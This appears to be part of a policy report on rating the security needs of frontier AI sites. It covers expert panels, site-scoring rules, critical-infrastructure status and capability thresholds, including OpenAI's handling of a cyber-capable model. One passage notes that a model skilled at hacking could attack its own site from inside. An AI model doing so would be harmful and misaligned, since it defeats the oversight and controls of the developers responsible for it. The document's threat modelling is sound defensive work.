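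Rounding also happens earlier, when experts turn a probability into a score. Suppose three experts think an attack has an 18% chance of success and two think 39%. They answer 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.4 and round to 1. But their probabilities average 26.4%, which is a score of 2. An organiser can avoid this error by collecting percentages and converting only their average to a score.

### Delphi

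Delphi, the oldest of the main formal methods for running expert panels, comes from RAND itself. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces it to experiments by logicians and mathematicians there in the early 1950s. According to *The Delphi Technique*, the method's first notable use was a US Air Force project in which experts worked out bombing strategies from the viewpoint of Soviet planners. People who rate AI sites also have to guess what a hostile state would do.

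Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists three defining features: nobody learns who gave which answer, the organiser controls the feedback between rounds, and a statistic represents the group's opinion. In practice, a Delphi panel runs like this:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary without names. It usually includes the median and the *interquartile range*, which contains the middle half of the answers.
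3. Each expert answers again. Those outside the range either revise their answers or defend them.
4. The organiser circulates the arguments and repeats the process until opinions settle or the planned rounds run out.
5. The organiser reports the result, for example the final median.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of the Delphi method with four questionnaires. Three rounds typically take three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026).

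Anonymity makes it easier for a junior engineer to contradict a famous one. But Dalkey reports that opinions usually converge over the rounds, and this can happen for bad reasons. For example, when only experts outside the range have to defend their answers, they can avoid that work by moving towards the middle. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* concludes that Delphi supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". It advises organisers to fix the stopping rule in advance and to report who counted as an expert, how many dropped out and which statistic defined consensus.

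RAND used repeated feedback to score attacks on model weights, as the Delphi method does. Unlike in Delphi, the experts also met face to face, and no formula produced the final scores.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a modified Delphi with two rounds of answers and a conversation between them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies it to AI:

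1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the material alone and makes a first estimate, with written reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The organiser shows the group its estimates, and the experts talk through their differences.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately makes a second estimate and is free to keep the first.
4. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically.

For each question, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their percentage confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. This is meant to reduce overconfidence.

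The experts never have to agree. The discussion is for sharing evidence and clearing up ambiguous wording, which is a common cause of apparent disagreement. RAND's workshops could have served the same purpose, but IDEA also records what each expert thought before and after the discussion.

### Cooke's performance-weighted method

Delphi and IDEA usually count every expert equally. Roger Cooke's *classical model* gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe how it works:

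1. The experts answer the questions of interest and a set of *calibration questions* from their own field. They don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the organiser does, or soon will.
2. For each quantity, they give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the truth.
3. The organiser scores each expert's *statistical accuracy*, the probability that someone whose ranges were honest and correct would do this badly by chance.
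4. The organiser also scores *information*, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. The organiser multiplies the two scores and gives zero weight to anyone below a cut-off for statistical accuracy.
6. The organiser combines the experts' full probability distributions, using these weights.

If *A* is an expert's statistical accuracy and *I* is their information score, the weight of expert *i* among those above the cut-off is

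*wᵢ* = *AᵢIᵢ* / Σ *AⱼIⱼ*

Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten calibration questions, and seven of the true values fall outside them. If each range really had a 90% chance of containing the true value, the probability of seven or more misses would be about nine in a million. This expert would have almost no influence on the panel's scores, regardless of reputation.

Here is an invented panel with a cut-off of 0.05:

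| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 56% |
| Q | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 44% |
| R | 0.001 | 3.0 | 0.003 | 0% |

Expert R gave the narrowest ranges and may have been the most persuasive person in a discussion, but has no say in the result.

The sixth step combines the experts' full distributions because averaging the ends of their ranges can produce a range that no expert believes. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, while combining the distributions keeps both possibilities. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates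 was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200, even with equal weights.

### Tests of accuracy

Most individual experts do badly on calibration questions. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate in 33 applications of the classical model between 2006 and 2015.

In a 2017 paper, Colson and Cooke tested whether weighting helps by using 80% of each study's calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to compare weighted with unweighted panels. Weighted panels did better in 26 of the 33 studies, on a score that multiplies statistical accuracy by information. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions, and weighted panels did better in 42. They were slightly less statistically accurate (0.43 against 0.54 on average),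 but their narrower ranges made up for it.

Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates with the true values. Averaging the experts' middle estimates produced errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the weighted method. Weighting therefore cut the error by about 39%, not the 65% they report. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights cut it by about 32%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining the full distributions, which any organiser can do without calibration questions.

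The weighting itself warrants caution. Cooke devised the method and co-wrote both tests of it, and the 49 studies in the later test include the 33 from the earlier one. Results from other researchers are mixed. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen found that weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, a result that could be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the comparison to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that these tests, which left out one question at a time, were biased against weighting.

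A panel on AI security would also struggle to find good calibration questions. An organiser could base questions about ordinary hackers on the unpublished results of test attacks that companies commission on themselves. But there are hardly any comparable results for a state's top-priority operations, which RAND's experts disagreed about most.

### Panels on AI and cyber risk

Two studies from 2025 used IDEA to estimate how much AI helps attackers. Both show how expert panels behave, but neither can show whether the experts were right, because nobody knows the true answers.

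*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of an AI model. They received a baseline of 25% without AI and descriptions of five increasingly hard puzzles from Cybench, a test of hacking skill. For each puzzle, they made an estimate assuming that it was the hardest the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

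Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues then dropped answers from two who had misunderstood the task. The experts had worked in two groups with identical material, and their usable answers for the fourth puzzle were:

| | First estimates | Average | Final estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 52% | 60%, 55%, 60% | 58% |
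| Group B | 35%, 32% | 34% | 33%, 33% | 33% |

Discussion brought the members of each group closer to agreement but widened the gap between the two groups from 18 percentage points to 25. Group A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought real malware development was too messy for success at isolated puzzles to mean much. An organiser with only one group would have seen near-unanimity and not known about the other answer. On RAND's scale, Group A's answer would be a 3 and Group B's a 2.

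Five people are far too few to establish a general pattern. But running two separate groups takes few resources and reveals something that even a well-run single group cannot.

The second study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues' *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), gave experts more time and a longer list of questions. Nine of the 43 people invited took part. A full set of answers for one ransomware scenario required 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons, over two rounds. To reduce the work, the organisers skipped steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. One expert still gave a figure three times lower than the supplied baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every difficulty level of one factor.

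The organisers also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so equally wide ranges from two experts on the same panel could reflect very different degrees of doubt. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. A site rating that requires an estimate of loss as well as the chance that an attack succeeds will probably have the same problem.

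Because experts' time is the main constraint, Lorenz and Fritz tried using AI models in place of experts. They assigned different professional roles to five copies of a model, had them answer anonymously, and gave them a summary before another round. On Murray and colleagues' malware questions, a GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of two human groups by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the human groups differed from each other by 16.6. In separate tests with known answers, the models predicted AI agents' scores on three hacking benchmarks with an average error of about 5 points.

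Predicting one benchmark score from others is much easier than judging whether a spy agency can get into a building. The final answers of an AI panel can also look more certain than they are. After feedback, copies of the same model in different roles differed by only 0.5 points per question, but different models in the same role still differed by 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between models.

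AI panels are already useful for testing questions before human experts see them. In the ransomware study, the models' estimates of ransom payments were oddly low. Their written reasoning showed that most had read an ambiguous instruction differently from the humans, and clearer wording removed most of the gap.

### Consensus or a spread of views

An owner must eventually decide whether to buy a safeguard, and a single score is easy to put into a rule. To show how the panel reached that score, an organiser could also publish, for each vector, the number of experts who answered, the number who gave each score before and after discussion, and the main reasons on each side. An owner who worries most about attacks by states could then adopt a safeguard that only two in five experts thought necessary.

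A larger panel would not remove the need for this. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi with 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The interval measures uncertainty in the average opinion of experts like these. If the experts share a mistake, adding more of them would narrow the interval around the wrong number. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise beliefs rather than real-world frequencies, and that small changes to their definitions of harm could move a risk across the 10% line they use for comparison. RAND's line between a score of 1 and a score of 2 is just as sensitive to small changes in definition.

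A consensus score can make sense when the experts share good evidence and their remaining differences come from misunderstandings, which is roughly the case for digital attacks by criminals. For physical access, human intelligence and state attackers, it would mostly hide that the panel doesn't know the right score.

### Panel members who work for the firms being rated

Fourteen of RAND's 32 interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, the kind of firm whose security the levels grade. RAND needed them because few other people know how developers store and use weights. But their employers have a stake in the answers, which can bias them in either direction. A company saves money if the panel judges an attack infeasible, because it doesn't have to buy a safeguard against it. If it has already paid for the safeguard, it gains when rivals have to buy it too. A head of security may also welcome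 a high score as an argument for a bigger budget. An organiser therefore cannot correct for bias by adding half a point to every answer from industry.

Suppose five outsiders on a nine-person panel score an attack 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, which averages 1.8 and rounds to 2. If the other four members, all company employees, each score it 1, the panel's average falls to 1.44, which rounds to 1, and the safeguard drops out. The employees may be right, or they may be thinking of their own company's defences instead of the SL1 victim that RAND's scores assume. The organiser should ask for their reasons and publish the averages with and without their scores. For many attacks, both averages will round to the same score, so the conflict of interest will not affect the result.

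Anonymity only partly protects scores from experts' conflicts of interest. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their experts may have had commercial or policy interests, but argue that collecting responses anonymously and reporting them in aggregate limited any individual's influence. That is reasonable with 272 experts. On a panel of nine, however, one person can decide a score, and an interest shared by several members affects the total even if they are anonymous. The organiser, at least, needs to know who each expert works for. In the malware pilot, Murray and colleagues put experts from the same organisation in different groups so that no employer could dominate a discussion.

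Cooke's weighting doesn't detect deliberate bias either. Panel members have no reason to bias their answers to the calibration questions, so they can answer those honestly, earn a large weight, and then give biased answers to the questions that affect their employer.

RAND would have lost nearly half its interviewees if it had excluded company staff altogether. It is better to let company staff supply evidence and argue their case in the discussion, but base the published score on the votes of people without a stake. The SL5 Task Force, whose members include staff from AI developers and chip suppliers, could do the same. Finding enough people without a stake is difficult, particularly for questions about states, where the best-informed experts often work for a government with its own interests.

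## Scoring how much a site matters

Expert panels estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. To decide where to put protection, an owner also needs to know how much each site matters. This requires facts about the site, such as its size, contents and customers, and a rule for turning them into a tier. Governments have used such rules for office buildings, chemical plants, computer systems and the power grid. Some rules add points, while others multiply factors, take the highest factor or set fixed thresholds.

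The choice of scoring rule can change the ranking even when the facts stay the same. In an invented example, Site A is a campus where a developer trains new models, Site B is a group of data centres that serves users in one region, and Site C is a small cluster where staff experiment on a copy of the developer's best model. Each site has three scores from 1 (low) to 4 (high), for the loss from theft, the loss from interruption and the difficulty of replacing the site.

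| Site | Theft | Interruption | Replacement | Sum | Product | Highest | Power | Above 100 megawatts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 400 MW | Yes |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 80 MW | No |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 MW | No |

No two of the four rules rank the sites in the same way.

### Adding points

US federal agencies grade their buildings using the points system in the Interagency Security Committee's *The Risk Management Process* (2024). A building gets 1 to 4 points for each of five factors: how critical its mission is, its value as a symbol, the number of people in it, its floor area and the threat to its tenant agencies. A total of 5–7 points means Level I, 8–12 Level II, 13–17 Level III and 18–20 Level IV. The tenants and their security organisation can then move the building up or down one level to account for anything the points don't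 cover, if they record why. There is also a Level V, which no building can reach on points alone.

The level determines a building's protection until someone assesses its risks in detail. That assessment is repeated every five years at Levels I and II, and every three years at higher levels.

Because the scores are added, a low score on one factor can offset a high score on another. Suppose a small, anonymous building houses a communications centre that the national leadership depends on. It gets 4 points for its mission and perhaps 1 for each of the other four factors, a total of 8, which is Level II. A large, ordinary office with 4 points each for people and floor area and 2 for each of the other factors gets 14, which is Level III. The one-level adjustment can raise the communications centre only to Level III, the same as the office.

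The office also gains points from double counting, since large buildings usually hold more people. A scheme for AI sites would have the same problem if it gave separate points for megawatts, number of chips and computing capacity, because all three rise together.

The invented sites A and B tie when their scores are added. A scores one point more than B for theft and one more for replacement, while B scores two more for interruption. An owner who treats the two sites as equal is accepting that trade-off, probably without having thought about it. C comes last, two points behind A, although a thief could take equally valuable weights from A and C.

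### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards sorted high-risk US chemical sites into four tiers until July 2023, when Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse. Any site with more than a set quantity of one of 322 listed chemicals had to report it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Two of the agency's staff, McClure and Easton (2022), in *CFATS Risk Tiering*, give the formula it used:

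Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

CISA based its threat scores on the views of intelligence agencies and other experts. It measured consequence by how many people might die, which it estimated by modelling the spread of a gas cloud or blast over a map of where people are by day and night. Sites with the highest results went into Tier 1, and those below the Tier 4 cut-off dropped out of the programme.

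Multiplying these three factors makes sense because harm requires all of them. If nobody wants to attack a site, or no attack could succeed, the expected loss is close to zero however many people live nearby. Deaths can also be multiplied meaningfully, since 200 deaths are twice as many as 100.

AI schemes could copy how the programme handled vulnerability. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* lists inherent features that make a site less vulnerable, such as underground storage and containers too large to carry off easily. The list excludes guards and fences. If they counted, a site could hire guards, drop to a lower tier and then use that tier to justify dismissing the guards.

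CISA also counted the harm that stolen chemicals could do where the thief would use them, for example in a subway car at rush hour, so a remote warehouse could rank high. The same logic applies to model weights, because the harm from a stolen model does not depend on what is near the data centre it came from.

Outsiders found the results hard to check because CISA kept much of the method secret, though it had Sandia National Laboratories verify it. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Security* (2023) reports that government auditors found in 2013 that the earlier version of the tiers largely left out threat and vulnerability, and that CISA introduced the fuller formula in 2016.

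Multiplying the scores ranks A, B and C clearly, but the ranking is poorly justified. The scores describe the consequences of an interruption, and thieves can steal a developer's weights without causing one. C gets only a quarter of A's score because few people would notice if it stopped and the owner could easily replace it, but replacing the cluster would not recover stolen weights. If the owner gave C the lightest protection on this basis, thieves would learn which site is easiest to steal from.

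### Taking the highest factor

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, covers the US government's unclassified computer systems. Agencies rate each system by the harm that three kinds of loss would cause. A system loses *confidentiality* if someone sees information they should not, *integrity* if someone wrongly changes or destroys information, and *availability* if people cannot use the system when they need it. These losses correspond roughly to theft, sabotage and interruption. Each is rated low if its effect would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic.

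A system that holds several kinds of information takes the highest rating among them for each kind of loss, a rule NIST calls the *high water mark*. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system distributes electricity to a large military installation. Its sensor data rates high for integrity and availability, while confidentiality does not apply. Its administrative files rate low for everything. The whole system therefore rates low for confidentiality and high for the other two. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a leak could reveal how the system itself works.

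FIPS 199 keeps the three ratings separate. A companion standard, FIPS 200, merges them by taking the highest as the system's overall level.

Of the four rules, only this one puts C in the top tier. The weights have the same rating at any site, so C's owner can lower the site's score only by removing the copy, which would take it from 4 to 1. That gives the developer a reason to keep fewer copies, as RAND recommends.

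But a developer with copies at twenty sites would have twenty sites in the top tier, and the score wouldn't help it choose between them. A single top score also hides what the owner should do, since C needs protection from thieves and B mainly needs somewhere else to send its users. Separate ratings for theft and interruption avoid this. A would be 4 and 2, B 3 and 4, and C 4 and 1. Most owners would find those pairs more useful than any of the combined scores.

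### Setting fixed thresholds

CIP-002, a power grid standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), rates the computer systems that run the grid as low, medium or high impact, mainly using measurable cut-offs. In the current version, for example, a control system at a power plant is medium impact if its failure could affect 1,500 megawatts or more of generation within 15 minutes.

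In March 2026 the US energy regulator, FERC (2026), approved a new version with a different cut-off for control centres that run transmission lines. Each line gets points based on its voltage, and a centre whose lines total 6,000 points is medium impact. Local systems that mainly serve their own customers and pass little power on to others are exempt. The new version cannot take effect until related standards do, and Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 2028 as the expected date for those standards.

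NERC chose the 6,000-point line after a field test of 22 grid companies, some below the line and some above it. Across a range of simulated conditions, none of them had a problem serious enough to justify a medium rating. The test is good evidence that centres below the line can stay in the low category, but it does not show where serious harm begins, because the companies above the line also passed.

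Fixed thresholds are easy to apply, and two assessors with the same measurements will reach the same answer. Owners also know in advance which tier a new site will be in, but they can design around the thresholds. A power company can divide its plant's control systems so that no single one affects 1,500 megawatts. This serves the rule's purpose, because a failure then takes out less of the grid. But if an AI developer split a 120-megawatt campus into two 60-megawatt sites to stay under a 100-megawatt threshold, and kept the weights at both, a thief could steal them from either site.

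With a 100-megawatt threshold, only A is in the top tier. B and C get the same rating, although B's users would notice an outage immediately and C holds the more valuable model.

### Cox's critique and the replies

Much of the criticism of the arithmetic itself concerns the *risk matrix*, a table with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, and its categories are no basis for dividing a budget. Because users must interpret those categories subjectively, two people can rate the same risk in opposite ways.

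Cox's most serious charge is that a matrix can do worse than guessing when severe events are rare and mild ones common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the example behind it. The matrix has four cells: low risk if frequency and severity are both low, high if both are high, and medium if only one is. Let both scales run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5, and suppose that for every hazard

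frequency = 0.75 − severity

A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 has a true risk (frequency times severity) of 0.09, and the matrix rates it medium. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 has a higher true risk, 0.14, but the matrix rates it low. The matrix ranks every such pair in the wrong order, because the medium hazards all have a true risk below 0.125 and the low ones are all at or above it. Attacks on AI sites probably follow a similar pattern, with many minor attempts by opportunists and few serious operations by states.

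Vatanpour and colleagues then tested the problem on real data for the risks of twelve infections from blood transfusions in Canada. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix still put the infections in the right order. They produced a reversal only by adding four made-up hazards that fitted the trend in the data. They did confirm that the categories were crude, since risks that differed a thousandfold were all rated low. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. The test was small, and the severity figures were judgements to the nearest power of ten, so it shows only that the flaw does not always matter in practice, and we still don't know how often it does.

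Other defenders want to improve the matrix. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, praises the matrix for being simple and for letting others see what the assessors did, but says each output should be defined unambiguously, preferably in numbers. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a version whose cells get bigger as the risk increases, which the UK used in its 2020 National Risk Register. Members of the public used it to decide which of two risks was worse, and were right on 11 of 18 questions, compared with the nine expected from guessing.

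*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues instead for replacing such scores with real quantities. An *ordinal* scale shows only order, so 4 is worse than 3 by an unspecified amount. Any labels in the same order would be equally valid, but changing them can change the ranking even when the sites stay the same. If the labels used to score A, B and C were 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the sums would be 12, 13 and 10, so B would move ahead of A. The products would be 32, 32 and 8, so A and B would tie.

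An owner can avoid this by deciding what a point is worth. Suppose the worst case is that a thief copies the weights and an attacker then destroys the site. The total loss is the loss from theft plus the loss from interruption, multiplied by how long replacement takes:

loss = theft + (interruption × replacement)

| Site | If the scores are the actual amounts | If each point means ten times more |
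|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + (2 × 2) = 8 | 1,000 + (10 × 10) = 1,100 |
| B | 3 + (4 × 1) = 7 | 100 + (1,000 × 1) = 1,100 |
| C | 4 + (1 × 1) = 5 | 1,000 + (1 × 1) = 1,001 |

Adding the three scores gives a fair approximation when the possible losses are similar in size. When they vary widely, the largest loss makes up most of the total, so the highest score is the better guide. Losses from AI sites probably range from trivial to catastrophic, which favours using the highest score. Multiplying the three scores is a poor guide in both cases.

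Using real quantities does not solve every problem. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) examines the formula that CISA would later use for chemical sites. One difficulty is that threat and vulnerability can be correlated. Two more invented sites, Juniper and Larch, both have an average threat of 0.5 and an average vulnerability of 0.5. Juniper's loss would be 100 units and Larch's 150, so the formula gives 25 for Juniper and 37.5 for Larch.

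But suppose spies at Juniper tell attackers when its defences are down, so threat and vulnerability are both 0.9 half the time and both 0.1 the other half. Juniper's true expected loss is then 41. Suppose also that Larch's owner brings in extra guards whenever the threat rises, so one factor is 0.9 when the other is 0.1. Larch's true expected loss is then 13.5, so the formula ranks the two sites in the wrong order.

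SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* reports that Cox favoured models in which the defender chooses a defence after predicting the attacker's best response to each option. Suppose a thief who wants the best model has a 5% chance of getting it from site A and a 40% chance from site C. Cutting the chance at A to 1% doesn't help, because the thief would choose C anyway, but cutting the chance at C to 10% reduces the thief's best chance by three quarters. Scores that rate each site in isolation can't show this difference.

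### Which facts to score

Power is the easiest measure to check from outside a site, since satellites can see cooling equipment and substations. It gives a reasonable idea of how much computing would stop if the site failed and how hard the site would be to replace, but almost no idea of what a thief could take. Each generation of chips also does more computing per megawatt, so the amount of computing at a fixed megawatt threshold rises over time. Counting chips by type is more accurate but usually requires the owner's records.

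*Training compute*, the number of calculations used to train a model, seems to connect a site more directly to the models it produces. Lawmakers have used it to set thresholds in AI laws. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵.

A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would become less useful for rating sites as methods improve. If better methods keep halving the compute needed to reach a given performance every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. If the top tier required a model above 10²⁶, it would exclude the site that trained the later model, even though that model would be equally capable.

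Training a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations does not require an enormous site either. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 20,000 chips can complete 5 × 10²⁵ operations in about 72 days. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 30 megawatts, well below the 100-megawatt threshold in the example.

A lower threshold would include more frontier models, along with many that are nowhere near the frontier, and it would go out of date in the same way.

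A site's computing capacity is still a good guide to what its developer would lose if the site stopped working. For theft, the assessor should look at which weights the site holds and what those models can do. This information is harder to keep up to date than a power figure. Staff could copy a model to site C in an afternoon, which would raise the site's theft score from 1 to 4 with no visible change to the building. The rating therefore depends on the owner reporting every copy.

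The number of users is a poor measure of how much an interruption would matter. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the US non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week, but frequency of use doesn't measure dependence. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot can write them without it, while a hospital that has reorganised its night shift around a model may not be able to run that shift without the model. An assessor should ask what users would do in the first hour without the service, and what they would do after a week.

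Spare capacity at other sites reduces the loss when one fails, but all the sites share it. Suppose a developer has three regions, each able to handle 100 units of demand and each currently handling 70. If one fails, the other two can take 60 of its 70 units, leaving 10 unserved. If two fail, the last region can handle 100 of the total 210, leaving 110 unserved. Each region looks unimportant when scored separately, but losing two leaves eleven times as much demand unserved as losing one. The drone strikes in the Gulf caused a failure of this kind. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2010 National Academies study recommended that the US government pay more attention to the resilience of whole systems than to single facilities.

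The scores for A, B and C also omit sabotage. Tampering with a training run could corrupt a model that millions of people later use, even if the training site is easy to replace and holds nothing worth stealing yet. A fourth score for sabotage would probably raise A further above C. FIPS 199 already covers this kind of harm under integrity.

### Official status as critical infrastructure

Governments also rate whole industries. US law defines *critical infrastructure* as systems and assets so vital that their loss would debilitate security, the economy, or public health or safety. As of August 2026, the federal government recognised 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which did not include AI.

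ARI wants the president to add it, with CISA as the lead agency. Its proposed sector would include models and their weights, data centres, the design and manufacture of AI chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to users. ARI applies a test that CISA has proposed for new sectors, which has four conditions:

1. The sector's assets provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
2. Disruption would have debilitating effects.
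3. Existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage the risks.
4. The sector would benefit from the coordination that comes with the status.

Supporters have a strong argument on the second condition. A few companies build the models that many other industries rely on, so a flaw in one model can affect everything built on it. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that critical infrastructure status also brings practical help, often free, including incident response, security software and threat intelligence.

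The third condition is harder to establish. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that frontier models will eventually count as critical infrastructure, but possibly within existing sectors such as information technology. He said the space and cloud computing industries have also asked for their own sectors, and predicted that agencies would fight over which of them should lead on AI. If the information technology sector can already provide the same help, a new sector would require more meetings and do little for security. ARI replies that existing federal frameworks were not designed for threats such as poisoned training data, and that AI companies lack a shared way to coordinate.

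Under either outcome, sector status would not help an owner choose between A, B and C, because all three would belong to the proposed sector. The status also would not set a minimum level of protection. ARI separately asks Congress to give the executive branch the power to set one.

The UK has gone further with data centres, making them critical national infrastructure in September 2024. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would regulate data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. Like other fixed thresholds, these can miss sites that matter. A and B would be well above them, but C, which draws 5 megawatts and serves only the developer's staff, would not be covered even with the developer's best model on its servers.

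The European Union's NIS2 directive mostly rates the company instead of the site. Large providers of data centre services are "essential" entities, and medium-sized ones are usually "important". Both have the same basic security duties, but authorities can inspect essential entities at any time and normally check important ones only after signs of a problem. If one large company sold data centre services from A, B and C, all three would be in the same tier. The directive's definition of a data centre service leaves out sites that a company runs only for its own purposes, which could exclude A and C. The developer might still have duties under another category.

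The EU's AI Act comes closer to rating a site by what it holds. It requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to adequately secure the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats, whatever the size of the building, so it would cover C. But the Act has no tiers for sites, and the developer would still have to work out how much protection is adequate at each of the three.

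## How a model's capabilities set the protection it needs

Developers already rate their models by what the models can do, and use these ratings to decide how well to guard the weights. Each company publishes its rules in a *safety framework*, which lists *capability thresholds*, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company says a model needs stronger protection. One common threshold is the ability to help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon.

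### From test result to safeguard

The developer tests a model for a dangerous ability, compares the result with a threshold, and applies the security that the threshold calls for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing a measure of risk with a measure of how well the controls work. When the risk measure passes its threshold, the control measure must reach a level fixed in advance. The paper also recommends setting thresholds with a safety margin, because abilities can appear unexpectedly, and pausing development or deployment until the developer can reach the required level of control.

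A site needs the highest security level required by any model whose weights it holds. If sites A, B and C all hold copies of a model that requires SL3, all three need at least SL3.

A more capable model needs better protection, partly because it is worth more to a thief. A model that is good at hacking may also attack the site from inside, or attack other people's systems from there. OpenAI had to deal with both dangers in 2026.

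### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

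OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

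OpenAI acted before it had all these results. On 6 August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and the next day it announced new controls in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). They included isolated test environments, limits on network access, more monitoring, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. OpenAI also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released the model on 3 September.

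Acting on "cannot rule out" is sensible, because a thief could steal the model before testing is finished. But OpenAI had to work out much of its response at short notice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, had pointed out after the 2025 revision that the framework did not yet specify how to respond to Critical capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework by 18 August, when it already had the model.

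OpenAI also lists security measures in its announcements without specifying which attackers they are meant to stop. Encryption and isolation help against both criminal gangs and states, but a state can get past versions that would stop a gang. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the announcements whether Astra's weights have something like SL3 or SL4 protection.

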